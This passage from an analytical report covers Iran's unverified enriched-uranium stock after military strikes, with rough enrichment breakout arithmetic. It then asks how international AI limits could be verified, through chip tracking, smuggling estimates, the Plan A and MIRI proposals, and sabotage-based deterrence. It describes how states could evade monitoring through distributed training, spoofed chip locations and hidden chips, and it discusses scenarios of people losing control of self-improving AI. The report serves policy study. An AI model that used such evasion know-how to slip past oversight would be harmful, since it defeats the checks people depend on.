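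On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum that left the fate of the enriched uranium to a final deal, with dilution in Iran under IAEA supervision as one option. A week later, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that Grossi had signaled inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, a day after Iran's foreign ministry said there was no plan to let them into the damaged ones. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July.

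### What the IAEA can no longer see

The agency has lost track of Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which is enough for about ten bombs by the agency's yardstick if Iran enriched it further. It has also lost track of another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium, including 184.1 kg at 20%.

Nobody outside Iran knows how much of this survived. The agency believes more than 200 kg of the 60% uranium is still at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. In June 2026 Grossi spoke of a "widespread impression" that the stock had stayed near the new Isfahan plant, as The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports.

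The second is that plant. The agency says it doesn't know the plant's exact location, whether it is operational for safeguards purposes, or whether it holds any nuclear material. Diplomats think it is in the Isfahan tunnels, though a senior diplomat told Reuters that its whereabouts remained unknown. If the diplomats who place it there are right, and so is the impression Grossi described, the uranium is in much the same place as an enrichment plant that no inspector has seen.

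Enriching the 60% uranium to weapon grade would not take long. Making one significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Starting from 60%, it takes about 60 units if the waste is left at about 20% enrichment. Iran's newer IR-6 centrifuge does around five units a year, so a single working cascade of 174 machines could produce that quantity in about four weeks. Iran would then have to turn the gas into metal and build a weapon, and the strikes destroyed equipment and killed people it would need for that.

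Inspectors still visit only one declared site in Iran, the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which runs on Russian fuel. They checked its fuel and design in September and October 2026. Iran gave them no access to any other declared site, including the research reactor in Tehran.

### The referral and the November board meeting

The board referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, 15 months after its June 2025 finding. The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

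Unlike the 2006 referral, this one is unlikely to lead to new sanctions. Russia and China, which can veto any measure, say the referral "lacks a legal basis". Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, quoted in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), called it "an exercise in futility".

When the board met again in November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran's ambassador had said in September that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". Grossi has tried to find a middle course. Arab News reports that he proposed reviving parts of the Cairo agreement and asked for "incremental steps", and that his report acknowledged the attacks had created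 "an unprecedented situation".

Iranian officials have set several different conditions for the inspectors' return:

- In September Pezeshkian said that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement.
- In a letter of 3 November, Iran said that normal inspections were impossible while Trump was threatening further attacks. It also promised to resume its obligations once conditions allowed, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).
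- In mid-November a deputy foreign minister said that the war had to end permanently first.
- On 29 November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that the IAEA could not demand access to the attacked sites until it condemned the strikes, according to Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026).

Grossi had already told the board that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law, so Eslami seems to be demanding something more explicit.

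### Does the gap mean that Iran is building a bomb?

In its central finding, the agency says it is "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared uranium. This means that inspectors can't rule out diversion, not that they have evidence of uranium going into a weapon. Tabnak, an Iranian outlet, makes this distinction in its introduction to the report, and although it has a reason to stress the point, it is correct.

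The other public evidence is limited. In October Grossi said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). That is mildly reassuring about the three known plants, but we learn little from it about tunnels or an unknown site. The vehicles near the tunnels in February could have been moving uranium, equipment, or nothing of importance.

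Iran's refusal to admit inspectors is weaker evidence of guilt than it would have been before the strikes. Even an innocent Iran now has a reason to hide its uranium, because anything it tells inspectors about the location may also reach the bombers. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that before the strikes an innocent Iran had a 20% chance of keeping inspectors out and a guilty one had a 90% chance. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance of a secret bomb effort should then have raised that to about 53% after a refusal. If the strikes raised an innocent Iran's chance of refusing to 80% and left a guilty one's at 90%, the same refusal should raise the estimate only from 20% to about 22%.

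Military strikes also make inspectors look more like part of the attack. Military action has followed IAEA findings on Iran twice, The Business Times notes, and Iran accuses its enemies of using the agency's legal authority as cover. The United States has offered up to $20 million and possible relocation for information about Iran's nuclear program. Paying insiders makes sense because they have exposed many programs. But Iran claims the reward could tempt the agency's own staff to spy, and IAEA chief Rafael Grossi had to promise Tehran in writing that inspectors would protect confidential information. Iran is still bound by its safeguards agreement, which has no exception for war.

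### Do strikes delay programs?

Researchers who have compared cases disagree about how much strikes delay nuclear programs. The political scientist Dan Reiter (2005) concluded that preventive attacks had mostly failed, and that even the strike on Osirak had done little to slow Iraq. Attackers often don't know about all the sites, and a government that expects another attack disperses and hides what is left. Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann were somewhat more favourable in *Attacking the Atom* (2011), a study of attacks from the Second World War to 2007. They found that strikes could delay a program but warned that the conditions behind earlier successes might not exist in Iran.

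There have been too few attacks to settle whether strikes stop weapons programs, and any estimate of the delay depends on what would have happened without the strike. Someone who thinks Osirak would have produced plutonium by 1985 will conclude that Israel's attack delayed Iraq by years, while someone who thinks inspectors would have caught the attempt will see almost no delay.

The cases suggest that bombing is more likely to work when a country can't rebuild what it lost or try another method. Syria's program depended on one building, which foreigners had built and no supplier replaced. Iraq also lost its reactor for good, since France never rebuilt it, but its engineers could try another method. Iran has made its own centrifuges for decades and knows how to enrich uranium to 60%. The strikes could destroy its machines and kill some of its scientists, but the Stimson Center is right that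 the knowledge survives. The center also argues that the threat of war can speed up a decision to build a bomb. There is no public evidence that Iran has made that decision.

The strikes of 2025 and 2026 did more than Stuxnet or the 2015 deal to reduce Iran's known enrichment capacity, taking most of it out of use. If the Pentagon's later estimate is right, they also delayed Iran at least as much as the deal, which kept it about a year away from enough material for one bomb. But the deal shipped out or diluted most of the enriched uranium, and inspectors could check each month that Iran was keeping to the limits. The strikes left the most dangerous material in Iran and ended the checks on it. That may not matter much for a while if the 60% uranium is buried under rubble. But if Iran has moved even a tenth of it to a small hidden plant, the damage at Natanz and Fordow can't be used to judge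 how far Iran is from a bomb.

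## Would a secret AI project be easier or harder to find than a secret weapons program?

A secret AI project in one large data center would probably be easier to find than a secret centrifuge plant. It would use hundreds of times as much electricity and run on chips that only a few companies can make. But ordinary businesses already own millions of these chips, and a forbidden AI project would leave nothing like the uranium particles that exposed Iran's workshop in Tehran.

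### What would be forbidden

No international agreement in force limits how powerful an AI system a country may build. The simplest limit that researchers discuss is a cap on training compute, the number of calculations used to train an AI model. Scher and Thiergart (2024) use such a cap as an example in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, but they note that training compute only sometimes indicates how risky a system is.

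*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers many kinds of rules, such as one requiring developers to test, before releasing a model widely, whether it would help people get weapons of mass destruction. To check almost any of these rules, inspectors would first have to know which models, data and code a country's chips had run. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, thinks governments could verify several kinds of agreement, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices.

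Suppose the cap is 10²⁵ calculations, a number the European Union uses to decide which developers have extra safety duties. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and training might use 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would reach the cap in about a month. Inspectors would have to keep track of groups of thousands of chips, which is also the scale Baker and Kulp's team studied.

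### How the traces compare

| Feature | Secret nuclear program | Secret AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | A few kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Thousands of advanced chips, for months |
| Makers of the input | Any state that can build centrifuges or a suitable reactor | A few chip designers and factories |
| Physical traces | Particles that last for years; heat, if there is a reactor | Electricity use and heat, which stop when the work stops |
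| Staff | At least several hundred | Unknown, and likely to shrink as AI does more of the work |
| Copying the product | Every bomb needs more material | A trained model is a computer file |
| Lawful use | Power, medicine and research, at about 1,300 inspected facilities | Ordinary business in most countries |

The chip supply is the inspectors' biggest advantage. Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that only a few companies, including Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, can design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory, much as the 2015 nuclear deal let them monitor Iran's centrifuge workshops.

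They would have to do this in China too. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of findings by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If a quarter of that went missing, the loss could still equal nearly 1% of Nvidia's output.

Electricity use also helps inspectors. An H100 chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, uses about 1.3 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them need about 130 megawatts. That is more than 400 times what the National Academies panel expected a centrifuge plant to use if it could make ten significant quantities of uranium a year. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, about half as much as the plutonium reactor that the panel thought satellites could detect would produce. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes systems that already have more than 100,000 chips, cost billions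 of dollars and use as much power as a medium-sized city. Building one also takes power lines, cooling equipment and many construction workers.

Smaller data centers are harder to spot. One with 5,000 H100s would need about 6.5 megawatts, no more than a large factory. Scher and Thiergart worry most about distributed training, in which several data centers train one model over a network. This is less convenient than using a single site, but they expect that a state breaking an agreement would do it anyway. Inspectors might therefore have to monitor fairly small data centers as well.

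Past AI violations would be much harder to prove than past nuclear ones. Iran had months to alter its Kalaye workshop, but swabs still picked up uranium. A chip that has done forbidden work looks the same as any other chip. Once the operators had deleted the files, inspectors would have to rely on surviving records and what the staff told them.

Chips are as easy to count as fuel rods, but it is harder to know what each chip did. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which operators keep a register of their chips' work. Inspectors check the register and work out whether enough chip time is left over for a violation.

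Even a small gap in these accounts could matter at a large site. If 100,000 H100s ran for two months and inspectors could account for 95% of their time, the missing 5% would equal 5,000 chips running for the whole period. That is enough to reach the example cap if it all goes to a single project. The IAEA has the same problem with small measurement errors at large reprocessing plants.

The staff of a secret AI project might reveal it, as insiders in weapons programs did. But nobody knows how many people such a project would need, and AI systems that write code and run experiments would reduce the number.

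A finished model is also far easier to pass on than a bomb. Khan's customers could copy his drawings, but they still had to buy or make thousands of centrifuges. Someone who steals a trained model doesn't have to repeat the training, so a search for large training runs wouldn't reveal the theft. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping models in closely guarded data centers and monitoring everything that runs there, though they consider this difficult.

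### Proposed ways to detect a violation

Baker and Kulp's team divide the inspectors' work into two jobs. Inspectors must check that a country's declared AI work follows the rules, and that there is no undeclared work, either in known data centers or on unreported chips. The team propose six largely independent layers of verification for these jobs, based on earlier research and 18 expert interviews.

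Three of the layers are technical. Security features in the chips could log what each chip does, for confidential analysis. Network taps could read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. Sensors could measure power use and similar signals, while inspectors re-ran parts of the declared work on trusted computers to check whether the results matched.

The other three methods depend on people: programs that protect and reward whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These need no new technology, so governments could start them soon. Baker and Kulp's team considers satellite images and public records less robust, so it includes them only as supplements.

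The team thinks a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance alone. That is hard to accept for taps and sensors unless inspectors have already found all the chips to attach them to. These devices do for data centers roughly what the IAEA's seals and cameras do for nuclear material. To find a hidden site, inspectors would depend mostly on intelligence, informants and records of chip sales. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor AI computing, which would not require another government's consent.

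Baker and Kulp's team acknowledge several weaknesses. They expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, and engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices. Whistleblowers help less when few people know the secret or those people are loyal, and interviews help less when those people lie well. Verification could also leak trade secrets or give too much power to whoever runs it. Even if a country followed a technical rule perfectly, the rule might not prevent the danger it was meant for.

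Scher and Thiergart advise governments to track chips instead of searching for secret data centers. Few companies make the chips, while a hidden data center may be hard to find and distributed training lets many sites act as one. They describe two ways of locating chips:

- Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Governments could begin this immediately, but they would have to let foreign inspectors in.
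- New chips could report their own location by exchanging signals with servers around the world, since the delay shows roughly how far away a chip is. This needs no visit, but anyone who extracted the secret key inside a chip could fake its position.

Another proposal is to limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions efficiently but couldn't contribute efficiently to a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to set this up, but wouldn't have to see the operator's code.

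Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, given enough political will. But they also say that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed need years of research first. Both claims can be true only if inspectors enter data centers in person, the kind of access that states have most often refused.

### What chip smuggling shows

The closest thing to a real test is the American effort to keep advanced chips out of China. The United States restricted exports in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, but smugglers have still moved large numbers of chips to China.

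*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It found 132 online listings in China for restricted chips, and news outlets had reported shipments labelled as tea or toys.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total through the end of 2025 at about 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100e is the computing power of one H100. The median is about 3% of the world's stock of AI computing power and roughly a third of China's. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier built on the CNAS figure to estimate 452,000.

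Epoch AI estimated its total in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted, which came to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents, and then adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered cases. This gave a median of about 530,000. It also multiplied the likely number of Chinese sellers by their likely sales, which gave a median of about 700,000.

The result depends heavily on how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumed that authorities and reporters had found between 10% and 80% of the diverted chips, with a median of 25%. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, so the central figure is partly a guess by analogy. The low end of the resulting estimate is better supported, because the reported cases alone come close to it.

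Trade statistics provide separate evidence. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap of more than $3 billion in a restricted product is hard to explain that way.

Purchase records reveal much less. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* identifies at least 56 restricted chips in contracts of Chinese universities and research institutes between July 2025 and January 2026. Buyers often listed the chips among many other products in large orders.

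The biggest prosecution so far concerns servers worth about $2.5 billion. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other men with diverting such servers to China, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that one of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October. Super Micro is not a defendant.

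Prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023. In December 2025 an official from the US Department of Commerce went to inspect servers that were supposedly in storage. According to the indictment, they had already gone to China, and Sun had helped set up dummy servers in their place. The inspection came about two years after the scheme began, which is quick compared with most of the weapons cases, but too late to stop much of the equipment from leaving. It also shows that inspectors need to confirm that the machines are real as well as count the boxes.

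In another case, described by Bloomberg and cited by Epoch AI, a cloud company in Singapore had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could list only about 86,000 at the cloud company's sites. IAEA inspectors look for shortfalls like this in a nuclear plant's books. Such a shortfall doesn't prove smuggling, and Epoch AI allowed that none of these chips may have reached China.

Prosecutors have brought other cases. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes goods moving through Southeast Asia under false labels, and reports that the Commerce Department will require licenses, with some exceptions, for advanced chips going to five countries. Some chips reach Chinese users without being smuggled. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) cites a CBS News finding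 that Chinese-owned companies in the United States obtained advanced chips, and that some then leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia. American rules generally let Chinese customers rent computing power abroad, so inspectors can't tell who is using a chip just from its location.

Chip smuggling is an imperfect guide to what would happen under a treaty. The United States enforces its export controls with a small agency, and CNAS estimates that smugglers' profits in three cases came to more than twice that agency's yearly enforcement budget. China doesn't forbid the sale of smuggled chips, so its authorities have little reason to stop it. A treaty that China had signed would give them one. But reporters found many of these chips because sellers were advertising them, and a government hiding chips for its own project would not advertise.

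### How well outsiders can see data centers

Epoch AI, a small nonprofit, uses satellite images, building permits and local legal documents to map large American data centers and estimate each site's owner, cost and power use (404 Media, *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*, 2026). If it can do this with public information, an intelligence agency should be able to find most sites of that size in other countries too.

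Coverage is much worse for the total stock of chips. Epoch AI estimated that in early 2025 its database of AI computer clusters covered only 10 to 20% of the world's computing power in such clusters. The database included about 43% of Meta's computing power but none of Apple's, and its coverage of Chinese companies was particularly poor. Most of the missing clusters were unpublicized rather than secret, and their owners would have to declare them under an agreement. But inspectors could not use public data with such large gaps to check whether a country's declaration was complete.

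### How much computing power could a state hide?

The most detailed estimate comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario that forecasters at the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China limit AI together and monitor each other's data centers. A supplement on covert projects estimates how much China could divert if it began a year before the deal, assuming both governments acted competently.

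In the version of the supplement that readers quoted when the scenario came out, China could get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80% range, and the median was about 1.5 million H100e. Other accounts give different figures:

- Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, says that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% is close to the top of the supplement's range.
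- Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, write that about 99% of AI computing power sits in large data centers that countries could declare. That describes where the chips are, not how many a state could divert.
- In an online discussion, one of the forecasters said that the scenario's storyline gives the secret project about 500,000 H100e, out of roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. That is 0.25%.

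The forecasters' range is plausible if governments soon start tracking new chips from the factory, and much less plausible if they wait. It looks optimistic given that about 3% of the world's stock of chips had already reached China illegally by the end of 2025. But the stock is growing so fast that most of the chips in use in 2029 don't exist yet. If the forecasters are right about the 200 million, all the chips smuggled through 2025 would make up only about 0.3% of that total.

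A small percentage can still be a lot of computing power. By Epoch AI's count, xAI, a leading American AI company, had about 660,000 H100e at the end of 2025. A hidden project with 500,000 would have about three-quarters as much, although the forecasters expect open AI research to use about 200 times the hidden project's total by then. Whether the hidden project is dangerous depends on whether it needs to match the open projects or only to reach some fixed level of ability.

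The forecasters disagreed about covert projects and consider their analysis uncertain. The estimate also covers only the chips a state could divert at the start and leaves out the chance that someone discovers the project later.

### Does Baker's comparison with nuclear verification hold?

Baker argued in 2023 that, with enough preparation, verifying limits on AI development that uses thousands of specialized chips could become about as manageable as nuclear verification had been. Governments would need affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and an early, incomplete inspection system whose gaps they could close quickly once they had the political will.

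Baker's argument holds up well for chip production and large data centers. Compared with an enrichment plant, a chip factory is at least as hard to hide and a large data center uses far more power. The argument is weaker for chips that companies have already sold, because no international inspectors were counting them. Governments could fix this by starting to count, but they have not built the early inspection system he called for. Two years after making the argument, Baker and his co-authors acknowledged that a determined state could probably still defeat the technical checks.

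"Manageable" is also a fairly low standard. An AI agreement that worked only as well as the older nuclear safeguards, which missed the programs in Iraq and Libya, would leave spies and informants to find most hidden projects.

The assumption about chips is the hardest to guarantee. In the online debate about *AI 2040*, one critic argued that researchers will probably discover methods efficient enough to produce a superhumanly capable AI on modest hardware. Another participant replied that about 90% of progress in methods itself depends on large amounts of computing power, but gave no source. If the critic is right, tracking chips would stop working, however carefully inspectors counted them. Bomb makers have no similar option, because better designs can reduce the amount of plutonium or uranium a bomb needs but can't eliminate the need for it.

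## How long could limits on AI development hold without decisive force?

According to its forecasters, Plan A, the proposed deal between the United States and China, has only about an even chance of lasting ten years. Limits that had to last much longer would need either decisive force, meaning the ability to end a violation by force wherever it occurs, or a way to make each year safer than the one before.

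### Why a leaky regime might not be good enough

The nuclear nonproliferation regime failed to stop North Korea from getting the bomb. The world has survived this, partly because a government has to decide to use a bomb, and other governments can deter it from doing so.

Superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might emerge without anyone deciding to build it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a process they call intelligence recursion, in which thousands of copies of an AI researcher design the next generation of AI, which then does the same. Even a tenfold speedup in research would fit a decade of progress into a year. They think that people who started this process at full speed would probably lose control of it, and that a single loss of control would endanger everyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads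 the team behind Plan A, told Rodriguez and Cox that people control AI far less well than they control nuclear weapons.

If one unsafe AI system could cause a catastrophe, limits on AI have to stop every attempt to build one until somebody knows how to do it safely. Nobody knows how long that will take, and even a small chance of failure each year adds up.

The argument depends most on its claim about a single system, which nobody can check because nobody has built a superintelligence. Someone who expects the first superintelligences to be controllable can accept the rest of the argument and still be content with a regime about as good as the nuclear one.

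### Adding up the yearly risk

Suppose five governments or groups want to break the limits, and each has a 1% chance per year of secretly building a dangerous system. The chance that all five fail in a given year is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. The chance that they all fail for twenty years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

The table shows the chance that none of the five succeeds.

| Each violator's yearly chance of success | Over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 50 years |
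|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 78% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 61% | 29% |
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 8% |
| 3% | 22% | 5% | Under 0.1% |

Inspectors would have to keep each violator's chance of success to about one in a thousand per year to have a 90% chance of getting through twenty years without one succeeding. If only one success in ten would be a disaster, the 0.1% row would give the odds of avoiding disaster when each violator has a 1% chance of success per year.

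The nuclear record gives a rough check on the 1%. Iraq, Libya, Iran, North Korea and Syria spent a combined total of about 70 years on secret nuclear work while they belonged to the treaty, counting Iran only until 2003. One of them got a bomb, which works out to 1.4% per year of trying. With only one success, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.04% to 8% at 95% confidence. The chance that five violators would all fail for twenty years is 96% at the low end of that range and almost zero at the high end.

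The calculation also assumes that the violators' chances are independent and never change. If all five depend on the same thing, such as whether inspectors can trace chips, they will tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, where they could only succeed in the same year, five violators pose no more risk than one, and the twenty-year figure rises from 37% to 82%.

Not knowing how good the inspectors are also changes the result. Suppose they are equally likely to hold each violator's chance of success to 0.1% a year or to 1.9%. The average is still 1%, but the chance that no violator succeeds in twenty years is 53%. Ten years without a success would raise the probability that the true rate is 0.1% from 50% to 71%.

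Other connections make the limits less likely to hold. A state caught cheating gives the others a reason to leave, and cheaper training raises every violator's chances at once. If each violator's chance starts at 0.1% a year and doubles every five years, the chance that the limits hold for twenty years falls from 90% to 60%.

### What cheaper training does to a limit

Researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less computing power. If the requirement falls threefold every year, it will be 243 times smaller after five years. A model that once took 10,000 H100 chips running for a month to train would then take about 41 chips for the same time.

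Estimates of the yearly gain are rough. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the gain was about fourfold a year.

| Yearly gain | Reduction after five years | H100s needed for a month, if 10,000 were needed at first |
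|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (halving every 14 months) | About 20 times | About 510 |
| 2.8-fold (halving every 8 months) | About 180 times | About 55 |
| 3-fold | 243 times | 41 |
| 4-fold | 1,024 times | 10 |
| 5.3-fold (halving every 5 months) | 4,096 times | 2 or 3 |

A dangerous system would probably need far more computing power than this at first, but the amount needed would fall as methods improved. Suppose it takes 10²⁹ calculations with today's methods. A hidden project with 500,000 H100s, the size in the Plan A storyline, would need about 16 years. If methods became three times as efficient each year for five years, it would then need about 24 days.

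The gains might slow under a treaty, since researchers need many chips to test new methods. They could also come in jumps that outsiders don't expect. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model cost much less to develop than leading American ones. When it came out in January 2025, senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. DeepSeek also published its model, which a covert project would not do.

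Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that once someone can train a dangerous AI on a university lab's equipment, rivals can no longer make agreements that work without trust, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered machines. He thinks governments could cheaply slow the decline in the equipment needed, but that stopping it might take measures that look authoritarian. This is one reason he wants limits to achieve their purpose within a few decades.

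### Plan A tries to finish before the limits fail

Plan A argues that people can slow down superintelligence until the world is ready, but doesn't claim they can prevent it, Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. In the scenario, companies keep improving AI under a ceiling that the United States and China raise together. In the mid-2030s, the companies pause at systems that match or beat top human experts, and use those systems to work out how to make smarter ones safe. Superintelligence follows in 2040, though Kokotajlo says the pause should continue if the safety work isn't finished.

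Under Plan A, companies have to publish their research, governments ban the methods they consider too dangerous, and AI improves mainly because the world builds more chips. *Additional research for Plan A*, a list of open problems from the AI Futures Project, gives the reason: "Algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't". A hidden project could copy a published method but would have trouble getting more chips.

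In the comments on *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*, a roundup by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the forecasters put the chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously degrade by 2040 at "more like 50%". Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports a similar figure from the scenario's own analysis, roughly 48% within ten years. The forecaster thought a hidden project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal, and about a 10% chance of reaching the level of the pause undetected before 2040.

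By these estimates, politics is about five times as likely to end the agreement as a secret project is to beat it. A 48% chance of collapse over ten years is about 6% a year, and at that rate the deal would have only a 27% chance of lasting twenty. The history of arms control also points to politics as the greater danger. The 2015 deal with Iran broke down because the United States left it, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026. Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments carry out Plan A, and his team gives only a 5 to 20% chance that they will try anything like it.

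Plan A includes the threat of force. The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each side's chips would stop working without regular messages from the other. If one side broke the deal, the other would destroy the violator's data centers and lose its own in return.

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that this threat has to work because the plan makes a breakdown more dangerous. The world's computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, while governments held back the software. The forecasters estimate that ten times more computing power makes an intelligence explosion (runaway AI progress) about five times faster. One that would have taken a year in 2030 might take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

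Davidson doubts that a government would carry out the threat. By then its economy would depend on the data centers, chip factories and robots it would lose, and destroying the cheat's machines wouldn't help it win the race that followed, because the cheat could already have copied its new AI elsewhere. The fear of retaliation that stops governments from attacking under nuclear deterrence would here stop them from punishing a cheat. Davidson leans toward limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly, but accepts that software leaks to hidden projects more easily. Improving software therefore makes cheating easier, while building more chips makes a collapse more dangerous.

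Another critic, in an exchange with the AI Futures Project, pointed out that radar can detect a missile launch, but the evidence of a dangerous AI project might be a panel of experts who disagree. Plan A also has no procedure for settling disputes before someone destroys a data center. Kokotajlo replied that open research and the mutual threat would still be better than having neither, and that he would welcome a better structure. That is a fair argument that Plan A beats the present situation, but it doesn't explain why a government in Beijing or Washington should put its economy within a rival's reach.

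Friedman thinks the plan wrongly assumes that because both sides share a fear, they could accept the same deal. Giving China access to American research makes the deal attractive to Beijing but probably unacceptable to Washington. He would start with limited inspections and narrow promises that governments could reverse. This looks more like how arms control has grown, but that growth took decades, and the programs forecasters fear might arrive sooner.

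### A stricter agreement

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft agreement meant to stop the AI race rather than slow it. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require monitoring of any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s. It would also forbid research that leads toward superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. As a last resort, members could sabotage or attack a project that breaks the rules.

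The ban on research makes sense because training takes less computation as methods improve. A group of 16 H100s, just small enough to escape monitoring, would need about five years to do 10²⁴ calculations. If methods improved threefold a year for five years, the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in about a week. MIRI thinks its agreement would work technically if governments adopted it now, but accepts that the political will is missing and that advances in AI could weaken the agreement.

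Plan A also describes a shutdown, Plan S, and says it might even be better. It still favors its own approach, on the grounds that a shutdown would probably be unstable. Governments that gave up the benefits of AI for decades would be tempted to leave, whereas under Plan A they would receive those benefits along the way. A hidden project would also matter more under a shutdown, because nobody else would have advanced AI to match it.

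Critics who favor a shutdown answer that Plan A is unsafe even if everyone obeys. One commenter on Mowshowitz's roundup argued that people would lose control of millions of expert-level AIs even under the strictest regulation. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether anyone could safely hold AI at the paused level for several years than about inspections.

If American and Chinese officials monitored research limits from inside each other's laboratories and learned of a very efficient method, both governments could use it in secret. An agreement would then last only if each government feared the technology enough to leave it alone without being watched. Kokotajlo's team also worries that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

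### Sabotage instead of a treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary halt would last. They write, "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged". They propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under it, any state that tried to dominate others with AI would expect its rivals to disable the project first.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a series of escalating measures a rival could take against an AI project. The rival would begin by spying, then secretly sabotage training runs so that the finished AI performs poorly. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centers' cooling or power supply, and later bomb the data centers. Burying a data center would add several years and great expense, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders. The paper argues that this deterrence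 already largely exists because AI projects are so easy to sabotage.

AI Frontiers' critique is that rivals can't see each other's AI progress well enough to know when to attack. Counting chips and data centers shows how much computing power a state has, but not whether its researchers have found a better method. If Washington mistook a Chinese cloud service for a race to superintelligence, it might attack without cause, and China might strike back. If it missed a real breakthrough, it would act too late. Both governments would know this, and each might attack early for fear that the other would.

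The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* doubts that fear of catastrophe would deter anyone. Because everyone shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the prize, a government that expects to lose if it stops may keep racing. Hendrycks and colleagues also worry that governments will reason this way, which is why they want sabotage to remove the prize.

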